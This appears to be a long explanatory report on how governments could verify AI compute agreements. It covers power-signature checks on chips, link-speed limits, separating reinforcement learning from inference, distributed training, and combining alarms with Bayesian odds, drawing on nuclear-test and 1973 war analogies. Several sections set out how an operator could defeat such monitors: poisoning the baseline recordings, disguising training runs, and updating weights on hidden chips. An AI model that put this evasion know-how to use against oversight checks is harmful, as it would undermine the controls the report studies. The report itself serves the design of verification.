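Kimpson (November 2026) tested one way of matching readings to declared work. In this *signature check*, the monitor records the permitted work on the operator's own chips and then watches for anything that looks different. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling and using a language model of 168 million weights to read prompts and write answers. All training was forbidden.

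1. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 statistics for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.
2. An *isolation forest* then learned what declared work looks like. It consists of 500 decision trees that split the windows at random until each one stands alone. An unusual window needs fewer splits to isolate, so it gets a higher score.
3. Kimpson set the alarm level using separate recordings of declared work, at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded.
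4. During monitoring, the program scored a new window every second and raised an alarm if three out of five in a row exceeded the level.

The check was built without examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, with 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among inference. It detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

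The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It was serving the model for less than half an hour, and although there were no alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The detection result is also limited, because all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, and Kimpson counted 47 of them as detected even though an alarm was already on when the training began.

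A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, but raised three alarms in the half hour of serving. So the experiment doesn't show that the signature check is better at detecting training. The check's main advantage is that the monitor can build it without collecting examples of every forbidden job and disguise, though the monitor still needs some examples of training to test it.

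### When the recordings are wrong

One set of recordings trains the forest, and the monitor uses another to set the alarm level. Kimpson introduced errors into each set to test whether a monitor would detect them.

| State of the recordings | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only answer-writing recorded | An alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
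| Idling missing from the first set but present in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training makes up about 5% of the second set | None of the hardest type detected | Fewer alarms than before |

If inspectors forget to record a kind of declared work, the check may raise constant alarms. These are a nuisance, but the monitor can tell that something is wrong. In the last two cases, the monitor gets no such warning. The second set contains work that the forest doesn't recognise, and the high scores for that work raise the alarm level. Hidden training then scores below that level, so the monitor sees no alarms, just as if the operator were honest.

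Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch while the recordings are made, to be sure the operator isn't training at the time. They should also record over several days, because in a smaller test, a check based on about four minutes of one day's recordings flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

The monitor can also run some known training to test whether the check flags it. Running ordinary training would have revealed the problem when idling was missing from one set, because the check then flagged only 0.17% of that training. But when the second set contained some training, the check missed the disguised training that was hardest to detect while still flagging more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would have missed the problem. The test job therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

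The experiment used one chip and one small model, a much simpler setup than a real data centre. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this check. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record each kind of work, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

The signature check has a more basic problem where some training is legal. The recordings would have to include the permitted training, so the check might miss other training that looks similar. When ordinary training made up 7% of the first set, the check flagged no part of a separate run in which the chip was openly fine-tuning a model. The check is therefore best suited to sites that have declared only inference. If a site has permission to train, the monitor needs to use re-running and compute accounting to establish that the training is the run the operator declared.

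### What a monitor could use now

Governments could start requiring declarations without any new technology. They could check declared chips through the inspections described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and check declared hours on rented chips against cloud providers' billing records. Baker and colleagues add that interviews and whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have precedents in other fields. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, some of whom might know that a declaration is false. How well interviews and whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

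Technical checks on inference are closer to ready than checks on training. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, where Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype check that re-runs inference and allows for the small random differences between runs. According to the report, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods, while evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, is a direction for future research.

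The same report finds that *confidential computing*, a set of chip features that can prove what code is running while keeping the data secret, is typically impractical for large-scale training. The technology also gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the chips, which a data centre's operator always has. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on models, but the pilot did not check a training declaration.

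Shavit's snapshots need chips with suitable security features and software, which many chips already in use may lack. Re-running also needs a trusted cluster, which *Mechanisms* calls "a tall order" because every party must be confident that it won't leak secrets. Compute accounting still needs better estimates of how efficiently each kind of job should run, and the signature check has not yet been extended beyond a single chip.

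## Handling reinforcement learning and large-scale testing

An operator can truthfully declare that almost all its chips are running inference and still be training a model. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating attempts at tasks while a smaller group updates the model's weights. Companies' own AI agents and large tests of finished models put much the same load on the hardware. One proposal is to ban training on monitored chips and check that they run only permitted models. This would obstruct pre-training far more than reinforcement learning, unless the checks become much stricter than those in early prototypes.

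### Where training and inference overlap

A reinforcement-learning run repeats a short cycle. Some chips run the current model on tasks such as programming problems, often many times each. A program or another model scores the attempts. Other chips use the scored attempts to update the model's weights, then send the new weights to the first group. The weights currently change every few minutes, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on ways to check that chips are not training.

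The backward pass helps classifiers recognise training, but only the chips that update the weights perform it. A monitor would be wrong to conclude that a site isn't training because a classifier has correctly labelled the other chips' work as inference.

The split between producing attempts and training on them depends on what fraction of the attempts the developer trains on. By the usual rule of thumb, producing a token takes two FLOP per weight and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, producing them takes a quarter of the FLOP. If it trains on the most useful 5%, that share rises to 87%. The share of chip time is usually higher, because chips tend to achieve low utilisation when generating answers one token at a time.

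Public evidence on how much compute reinforcement learning takes is old or coarse. Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure for fine-tuning, usually about 1% of pre-training compute, is probably too low now. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised the test score only from about 33% to 66%, so developers who want further gains this way may need far more compute.

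In an evaluation, as in the first half of the reinforcement-learning cycle, the model attempts many tasks and a program scores the results. Internal agents, which write code and run experiments for the company's staff, also produce long stretches of inference that don't serve customers. Anthropic's filing combines training, research and internal use in one figure, so it doesn't show how much computing goes to tests or agents.

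Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the growth of inference will affect governance very differently depending on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the division of computing between training and inference among the facts a monitor could verify now or soon. That is plausible for a site that only serves a chatbot. At a site doing reinforcement learning, the operator and the monitor would first have to agree on whether the model's attempts at tasks count as training or inference.

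### Allowing only verified inference

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI development, would first allow only inference on monitored chips and later permit verified training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines the first stage as verifying that monitored computing runs only inference from permitted models.

1. Operators remove the fast network that joins racks of chips, and the monitor limits the speed of the remaining connections.
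2. Devices on the cables record what enters and leaves each rack.
3. The monitor re-runs a random sample of the recorded prompts on the permitted model to see whether the answers match.
4. From time to time, the operator clears each rack's memory and reloads only approved weights.

Another approach is to change the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years on frontier training, during which factories would make only *inference-only chips*. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict operations needed for training and could be set up to run only approved models. The second restriction matters for reinforcement learning because it would stop a chip from running a model whose weights changed every few minutes. If the chip only handled the backward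 pass badly, it could still produce the model's attempts. Existing chips could still train models under the proposal, so a monitor would still have to watch them.

### How much data has to cross the links

Link limits rely on pre-training needing far more traffic between groups of chips than inference does. In pre-training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model calculates a correction for every weight and must combine its corrections with those of the other groups. In inference, the groups can work separately and exchange little with the outside except prompts and answers. The table follows a worked example in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights.

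| | Pre-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the link | A correction for every weight | Prompts and answers |
| Amount | 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes out and the same in, for each step | 72 chips × 10,000 tokens × 2 bytes, each second |
| Time | About 10 seconds a step | Continuous |
| Average rate | 268 gigabytes per second | 1.4 megabytes per second |

Pre-training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second, sending one set of corrections would take about 37 hours instead of a few seconds.

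It is less clear how low the limit could go without disrupting honest work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kilobytes per second for a rack equal to about 100 H100s. The estimate assumes Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month on 3 million H100-equivalents, which comes to about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per second for each rack. But this is an average over chips doing many different jobs. The rack in the table would need about 70 times that average, so an operator that put all its chatbot traffic on a few busy racks would exceed the limit.

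Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to setting off the alarm, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second, below the limit of 1 megabyte per second. They also tried a training method that exchanged results only once every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second and set off the alarm. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a monitor would have to make an exception for approved weights.

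The test used four chips running small models, which is far smaller than a real data centre. The monitoring program also ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings. Removing cables is harder to fake because an inspector can see that they are gone.

Even a perfect limit on communication between racks would not stop training inside a single rack. A rack of 72 B200 chips has roughly the computing power of 160 H100s and could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is a twentieth of the EU's threshold but 50 times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval. Limits on links between racks are therefore better suited to rules aimed at frontier runs than to rules with a very low threshold.

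### Why reinforcement learning may barely slow down

Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that link limits may not work against reinforcement learning, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* develops the objection. Generating the model's attempts at tasks requires little communication between chips, so a developer could run most of the computation on monitored chips and update the weights on far fewer hidden ones.

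How serious this is depends partly on how many chips are hidden. The essay assumes that about 5% of a developer's computing is hidden. Five percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about a million, roughly the number Koopmanschap and Barten thought would remain unaccounted for after a serious search. At the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, only 0.1% would be unmonitored. That would still leave about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under five months at 40% utilisation, but only if one operator controlled them all and could use them together.

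The essay's reply to its own objection is that any one of three stricter checks would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- **Accounting for more than 95% of computing or memory.** Once permitted inference explains that much, the remainder adds little to what a developer might already have hidden elsewhere.
- **Re-running outputs much more precisely.** Because a monitor has to tolerate small random mismatches, prototypes at the time left room for about 1% of a server's output to be something other than the declared model's answers. The essay would reduce this to 0.01%.
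- **Clearing memory every few minutes.** New weights would then disappear before the chips could make much use of them.

The first check is hard for honest operators to pass if the monitor counts computing, because any whose chips run less efficiently than the monitor assumes will seem to have spare computing time. Memory may be easier to count because the amount on each chip is fixed. The monitor can have the operator fill any memory that the permitted model doesn't need with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces. If the chips return the pieces quickly, they must have stored the data, which leaves no room for another model.

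Clearing memory looks furthest from practical use. In an initial test, the verification firm Amodo reportedly took about 24 hours to provably clear one rack's memory, and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Operators could shorten the process by keeping large storage drives outside the racks, but the time would need to fall from about a day to a few minutes.

When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three targets. A later note describes memory checks and more precise re-running as probably workable on short notice. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that got around such checks, but much less time if AI systems did the research. These checks could therefore provide time for an agreement, but a monitor shouldn't treat them as a permanent way to separate training from inference.

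### The dispute over putting inference first

On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she does not consider it useless. She also isn't urging researchers to go straight to *training verification*, or checking that training stays within agreed limits such as a maximum number of FLOP. She describes training verification as arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

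*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post published the same day, argues that verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It argues that working tools would allow the data centres to run again, making a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. David says he is not an expert and relied heavily on AI agents for the research. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company with a commercial interest, likewise suggests that such tools could provide, for example, proof that computing is "only being used for inference and not training".

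Others doubt that governments need to wait for either kind of technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the US and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors who could read job records and question staff might recognise a reinforcement-learning run without inferring it from network traffic. The difficulty is political because rival governments would have to let outsiders see some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

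The rule a monitor has to enforce determines which approach should come first. If governments ban all frontier training, inference-only checks fit the rule and could let existing services continue. Under the EU's law, or a treaty that allows approved runs, the monitor must handle legal training from the start. The reinforcement-learning objection also weakens the case for inference-only verification as a shortcut. If such verification works only when the monitor can explain more than 95% of a site's computing or memory, it needs much of the same accounting as training verification. Work on that accounting would be useful under either approach.

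### Training spread over many small sites

Link limits and searches for large buildings both rely on the assumption that a big run needs thousands of chips in one place. Developers have been weakening that assumption. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 separate participants, each using eight B200 chips, trained together on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. According to Import AI, the model would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024, so the run shows that the method works at a moderate size, well short of the frontier.

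Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require operators to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Joint training by many small groups would therefore already be illegal under the draft. But none of the groups would have to register on its own, and an inspector who found one might not realise that it belonged to a larger operation.

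MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports an attempt to close this gap. A member of the institute's governance team reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work at larger sizes. The team added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount on 16 H100s. In the simulations, the added limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. Each participant in the Covenant run would have exceeded the original limit, because eight B200s roughly equal 18 H100s.

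MIRI expects a secret frontier run to need tens of thousands of small sites and considers it highly unlikely that an operator could hide them all. Governments would have located most chips when the agreement began, technicians would have to visit every site, and the agreement would reward and protect whistleblowers. Inspecting one site could also produce evidence that leads to the others.

The strongest argument is that a plan that depends on visits to tens of thousands of places gives many technicians, landlords and electricity companies a chance to notice it. The chip count alone would not rule out such a plan, since a million unaccounted-for H100s would be enough for 62,500 groups of 16. The estimated number of sites is less certain, because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. If better algorithms made small sites more efficient, fewer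 people would need to know, and MIRI's case would weaken.

### Telling a test from a training job

Suppose a monitor finds 20,000 chips running a model on programming tasks day and night, with no customers. The operator calls it a safety test. Readings from those chips won't show whether that is true, so the monitor has to ask for evidence showing that the weights did not change, what the job was for, and where its outputs went.

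The weights are the easiest of these to check by technical means. The operator can give the monitor a hash of the weights before the test. The monitor then checks that answers from the beginning, middle and end of the test came from those weights. In a reinforcement-learning run, later answers would come from updated weights and should fail the check.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, could allow this without revealing the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The operator first commits to the weights, which took about 39 minutes for a model with 400 billion weights. Proving replies then takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested, so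 an operator could not prove every reply from a large test.

A random sample of replies would be enough to find a substantial change. If altered weights produced 1% of the replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the operator could not prove that it came from the original model. At FlashProve's reported speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100, proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 47 minutes. The monitor would have to choose the sample after the operator had fixed its record of all the replies, so that the operator could not prepare only the sampled ones.

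According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs would show which model wrote the sampled replies, but not what else the chips did or whether someone trained another copy elsewhere. Anthropic also doesn't promise that FlashProve's research paper, formal proofs and running code match, so a regulator would need an independent check before relying on it.

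To check the purpose, the monitor can ask for the test plan, ideally filed before the job starts. The plan should name the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts at each, the expected chip-hours and who will use the results. A test that runs three times as long as planned, or moves to a new model version every hour, needs an explanation. The plan is weaker evidence than the weights, because the same tasks and scoring programs can be used for both testing and training, and developers legitimately test partly trained models. For internal agents, a log of every job they start is more useful than a plan, because their work may change from hour to hour and an agent doing research may launch training itself.

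It is hardest to establish where the outputs go. A test may require keeping only the scores and enough attempts for people to review, but in reinforcement learning the attempts and their scores must reach the chips that update the weights. The monitor can therefore ask where the operator stored the attempts, who copied them and which later jobs read them. The job log that Dean and Larsen propose would already record whether inference outputs feed into training.

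Unfortunately, text takes up very little space. The busy rack in the link-speed example exchanges about 124 gigabytes of prompts and answers a day, which would fit on an ordinary disk. An operator may also keep the attempts for good reasons, such as investigating a dangerous answer, and decide months later to train on them. The monitor would then also need the records of the later training job. Under the EU's broad way of counting, the compute used to produce those attempts could count toward the new model's total, even though the chips were only running a test at the time.

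## Combining the signals and setting the alarm level

A busy cluster, regular swings in power use and a large chip order can all have innocent causes. A monitor therefore has to estimate the probability that an alarm is real and decide how high that probability must be before anyone acts. The estimate depends on the detector's error rates, but even more on how many permitted sites would set it off. A single good training detector would produce alarms worth following up if a treaty banned all training, but its alarms would be nearly worthless if most sites were training legally.

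### The odds that an alarm is real

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 1 case in 1,000 is a risky run, the odds are 1 to 999. The strength of an alarm is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

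Take the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built from chip readings, which detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose that all training is banned and that 1 case in 1,000 is a risky run:

(1 / 999) × (0.989 / 0.0306) = (1 / 999) × 32.3 ≈ 0.032

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, about 3.1%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are risky, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the 99,900 permitted cases, or 3,057. Only about one alarm in 32 is real, even though an alarm raises the probability of a risky run about 30-fold.

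Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's alarms were correct. This is far above the 3.1% because the base rate was much higher in their test, where training made up 867 of 1,404 runs. A monitor searching for something rare can use the test's detection and false-alarm rates, but not its share of correct alarms.

### When most sites are allowed to train

Now suppose that training is legal below some threshold and that 60% of permitted sites do it. The classifier recognises training, not risky training, so it flags 98.9% of those sites as well. Its false-alarm rate among all permitted sites becomes:

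0.6 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 3.06% ≈ 60.6%

The likelihood ratio falls from 32.3 to about 1.6, so an alarm raises the estimated probability of a risky run from 0.1% to only 0.16%. A better classifier would hardly help, because even a perfect one would flag every risky run and exactly 60% of the permitted sites, for a ratio of 1.67.

Adding a second training detector wouldn't help either. Permitted training would set off both detectors for the same reason a risky run would, so the combined ratio could not exceed 1.67. The monitor needs evidence that distinguishes risky training from permitted training, such as the size of the run, a missing approval or a mismatch with the operator's declaration.

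### Adding a power meter

Under a complete ban, a second detector can make a large difference. The power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues, with a target of 0.1% false alarms, caught 87% of simulated day-long runs that used the strongest disguise they found. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 870 (87% divided by 0.1%).

If the two detectors' errors are *independent*, the monitor can multiply their ratios. Independence here means that a permitted site that sets off the chip classifier is no more likely than any other permitted site to set off the meter. Likewise, a risky run that escapes one must be no more likely to escape the other. With both alarms sounding, the odds are:

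(1 / 999) × 32.3 × 870 ≈ 28

Odds of 28 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97%. In the example of 100,000 cases, the meter would cut the 3,057 false alarms to about three and keep 86 of the 99 real ones.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Base rate under a ban | Chip alarm alone | Both alarms, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 99.6% |
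| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 74% |

These figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real monitoring system. The chip classifier's rates are for 30-second windows, while the meter's are for whole days. A day contains 2,880 of these windows, so with a false alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip doing routine work would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A real monitor would have to convert both sets of rates to the same unit, such as alarms per site per day, before combining them.

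The meter's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The simulated innocent days are consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%, and at 0.44% the 97% figure falls to 86%.

### Why the two alarms may repeat each other

The two detectors are probably not independent, because both rely on power draw. It is one of the nine readings the chip classifier uses and the only thing the meter measures. A large batch of test questions, for example, might set off both.

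The table shows what happens as the two detectors' false alarms overlap more, with the base rate fixed at 1 in 1,000 and each detector's error rates unchanged.

| Share of the chip classifier's false alarms that also set off the meter | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 3.3% (complete overlap) | 46% |

With complete overlap, every permitted site that sets off the meter also sets off the chip classifier. The chance of a violation is then 46%, about the same as after a meter alarm alone, so the chip alarm adds nothing. A monitor who assumed the two alarms were independent would be almost certain of a violation when the chance was close to even.

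Kimpson and colleagues combine five-minute windows from the same instrument using a rule that assumes false alarms in different windows are independent. They warn that false alarms at a real site could be correlated, for example because a background load persists for weeks, so they would have the monitor set the alarm level using readings from that site.

Signals are more useful in combination when they have different innocent causes. Running a batch of test questions might set off a meter alarm, but it wouldn't make chips disappear from a register or lead an engineer to report a secret project. Even the engineer's report may not be fully independent, since an engineer who has heard about the alarm may be more inclined to find a colleague's work suspicious.

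The monitor must also decide what to do when only one alarm sounds. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a cheat facing several layers of monitoring has to evade all of them, which is true only if the monitor acts on any single alarm. If the detectors' errors are independent, this rule would catch 99.9% of risky runs but flag about 3.2% of permitted sites. If the monitor acts only when both alarms sound, false alarms almost vanish, but detection falls to 86% and a cheat has to evade just one detector.

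Using odds avoids this all-or-nothing choice because a silent meter also counts as evidence. The meter stays silent 13% of the time for a risky run and 99.9% of the time for a permitted site, so silence multiplies the odds of a risky run by 0.13. After a chip alarm, a silent meter lowers the chance of a risky run from 3.1% to about 0.4%. The monitor might still watch the site, but would have better candidates for an inspection.

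### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A 3% chance may be more than enough to justify a phone call and far too little to justify shutting down a cluster. The monitor should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater than the expected cost of acting, which means when:

odds of a risky run > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If officials consider a missed run 100 times as bad as a needless inspection, they should inspect whenever the chance of such a run is above about 1%. After a chip alarm, that chance is 3.1% under a ban, which justifies an inspection, but only 0.16% where 60% of sites train legally, which does not.

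Stopping a run requires much stronger evidence. Halting a permitted job on 60,000 chips for two weeks would waste about 20 million chip-hours. If officials considered that half as bad as missing a risky run, they would need at least a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2) that the run was risky before halting it. The chip alarm alone would leave the chance far below that. A monitor therefore needs several alarm levels, one for each action it might take.

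Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a score, and the monitor can also adjust the detector's sensitivity by choosing which score triggers an alarm. In the next table, the sensitive setting uses their published rates, and the other two use invented rates. The base rate is again 1 in 1,000 under a ban, and one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Missed runs per 100,000 cases | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
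|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | **300** | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 | 1,049 | **1,499** | 5,999 |
| Sensitive | 98.9% | 3.06% | 1.1 | 3,057 | 3,068 | 3,167 | **4,157** |

Each setting is best for one of the three costs, so nobody can choose between them from the detector's accuracy alone. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a sensitive setting, and a cloud provider to prefer a stricter one that doesn't flag its customers. That makes sense, because a provider loses business through false alarms, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed run. If providers do the monitoring, a regulator has good reason to set the alarm level itself.

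Rahman and Tajdari describe the classifier's scores as probabilities, but they trained it to give training and other work equal weight. If a score of 99% is based on an even chance beforehand, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for training, that score means about a 9% chance of training.

### How much doubt was acceptable in 1963

The negotiators who tried to ban underground nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963 didn't know how often their detector would raise false alarms, because some earthquakes looked just like tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how widely estimates of the number of such earthquakes varied. The first, second and last rows of the table cover earthquakes that could be mistaken for 5-kiloton explosions, equal to 5,000 tons of TNT.

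| When | Estimated look-alikes per year |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 20 (Soviet estimate) to 100 (US estimate) worldwide |
| 1959 | 700 to 3,000 worldwide, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China |
| 1962 | 10 to 15 in the Soviet Union, counting only events of magnitude 4.75 or more |
| Early 1970s, in hindsight | About zero in the Soviet Union and China |

The 1959 figures came from testimony to Congress by Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist. He overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated how reliably a good network could detect small events. There was little evidence to correct him, because only one underground nuclear test had taken place before the 1958 talks.

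The United States wanted the number of unidentified events to determine the number of inspections automatically, whereas the Soviet Union considered that a political matter. In 1960 the American negotiators proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified events, which they thought would deter cheating and would mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. In 1963 they wanted seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. This is supported by a United Nations record in which the US delegate explained the figure of seven partly as a move towards the Soviet position.

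The number of inspections the two sides were arguing over would have affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose there were 12 unidentified events a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited. Three inspections would have had a 25% chance of catching it, and seven a 58% chance. If four of the 12 events were tests, three inspections would have had about a 75% chance of catching at least one, and seven a 99% chance. Three inspections might therefore have been enough to deter a series of tests, but not an isolated one.

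In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner suggested to President Kennedy that the United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union and ask for two more that it could use only in the Kurile Islands. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles, where the Soviet Union had no important military installations. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. An AI monitor could similarly ask for extra inspections at commercial sites that often cause false alarms and hold few state secrets.

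A better test of whether an event was an explosion came too late for the treaty. Seismologists had been relying on the direction in which the ground first moved, which background noise often obscured. In the early 1960s they noticed that an explosion's *surface waves*, which travel along the ground, are weak compared with the faster waves it sends through the Earth's interior. In a study of Nevada events, earthquakes produced surface waves that were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions with interior waves of the same size. This comparison worked well because it added a different physical measurement rather than repeating the same one.

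Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Over the three decades after the talks, the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests. Exaggerated fears about events that resemble tests helped prevent the wider ban, though better estimates might not have saved it, since many in Congress opposed it for other reasons. Overestimating false alarms can therefore also do harm.

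The AI detectors' error rates also come from limited tests and may be too optimistic. A regime that permanently fixed its number of inspections based on these figures could end up with too many or too few. It would be safer to agree on a date for revising the number once real sites have produced some readings.

### How false alarms dulled the warning in 1973

The cost table assigns the same cost to every false alarm. But each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. An inspector who handled one chip alarm a day under the ban would see a real one about once a month. If staff dismissed half of all alarms unread, a detection rate of 98.9% would fall to 49% in practice.

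Something similar happened before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had called 1971 the year of decision but didn't attack. Israeli intelligence came to see him as "a case of crying wolf", according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that in April 1973 Israel's best source in Cairo warned of war in mid-May. Israel called up some reserves, but the attack didn't come. Military intelligence had considered an attack very unlikely, so the episode strengthened its reputation.

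In the autumn, Egypt announced an exercise for 1 to 7 October as cover for its attack, called up reserves and moved ammunition to the Suez Canal. In a memo written during the war, the CIA (1973) recorded that its analysts had seen the late-September activity as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises. On 3 October the head of research in Israeli military intelligence told the prime minister that the build-up was an exercise and reminded her that his service had been right in May. US intelligence, reporting the next day, did not expect war either, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

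The analysts had a reasonable case for discounting the mobilisation. If an army mobilises regularly whether or not it means to attack, mobilising has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does an alarm for training at a site that trains every week. But the analysts also discounted evidence that didn't fit an exercise well. Syria had 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries near the front, compared with two in May. On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which Brookings notes it had no reason to do for an exercise. Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low".

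Alarm fatigue was only part of the failure, which Brookings blames mainly on a fixed belief that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose. At the end of 1972, military intelligence had put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Such a low estimate is dangerous because, by Bayes' rule, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a chance of one in a million to only 0.1%. A monitor who is sure that a respected company would never break the rules will likewise explain away alarms about it.

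Because of the Cold War, governments later began announcing military exercises in Europe in advance, which made those exercises less ambiguous and any unannounced exercise suspicious in itself. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 extended this to 42 days, covered smaller exercises and allowed on-site inspections.

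Advance notice would help an AI monitor in the same way. Return to the example in which 60% of permitted sites train, and suppose that 95% of them declare it beforehand. The monitor now counts an alarm only if the classifier detects training that the operator has not declared. Undeclared but permitted training falls to 3% of permitted sites, and the false-alarm rate drops from 60.6% to:

0.03 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 3.06% ≈ 4.2%

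If operators don't declare risky runs, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to about 24, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.16% to 2.3%. The same classifier then gives an alarm nearly as useful as it would under a complete ban.

But an operator could declare a risky run as permitted training. If half of such operators did, the ratio would fall to about 12 and the monitor would miss those runs. Egypt's exercise had also been announced, with its dates, in the Egyptian press.

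## Investigating an alarm

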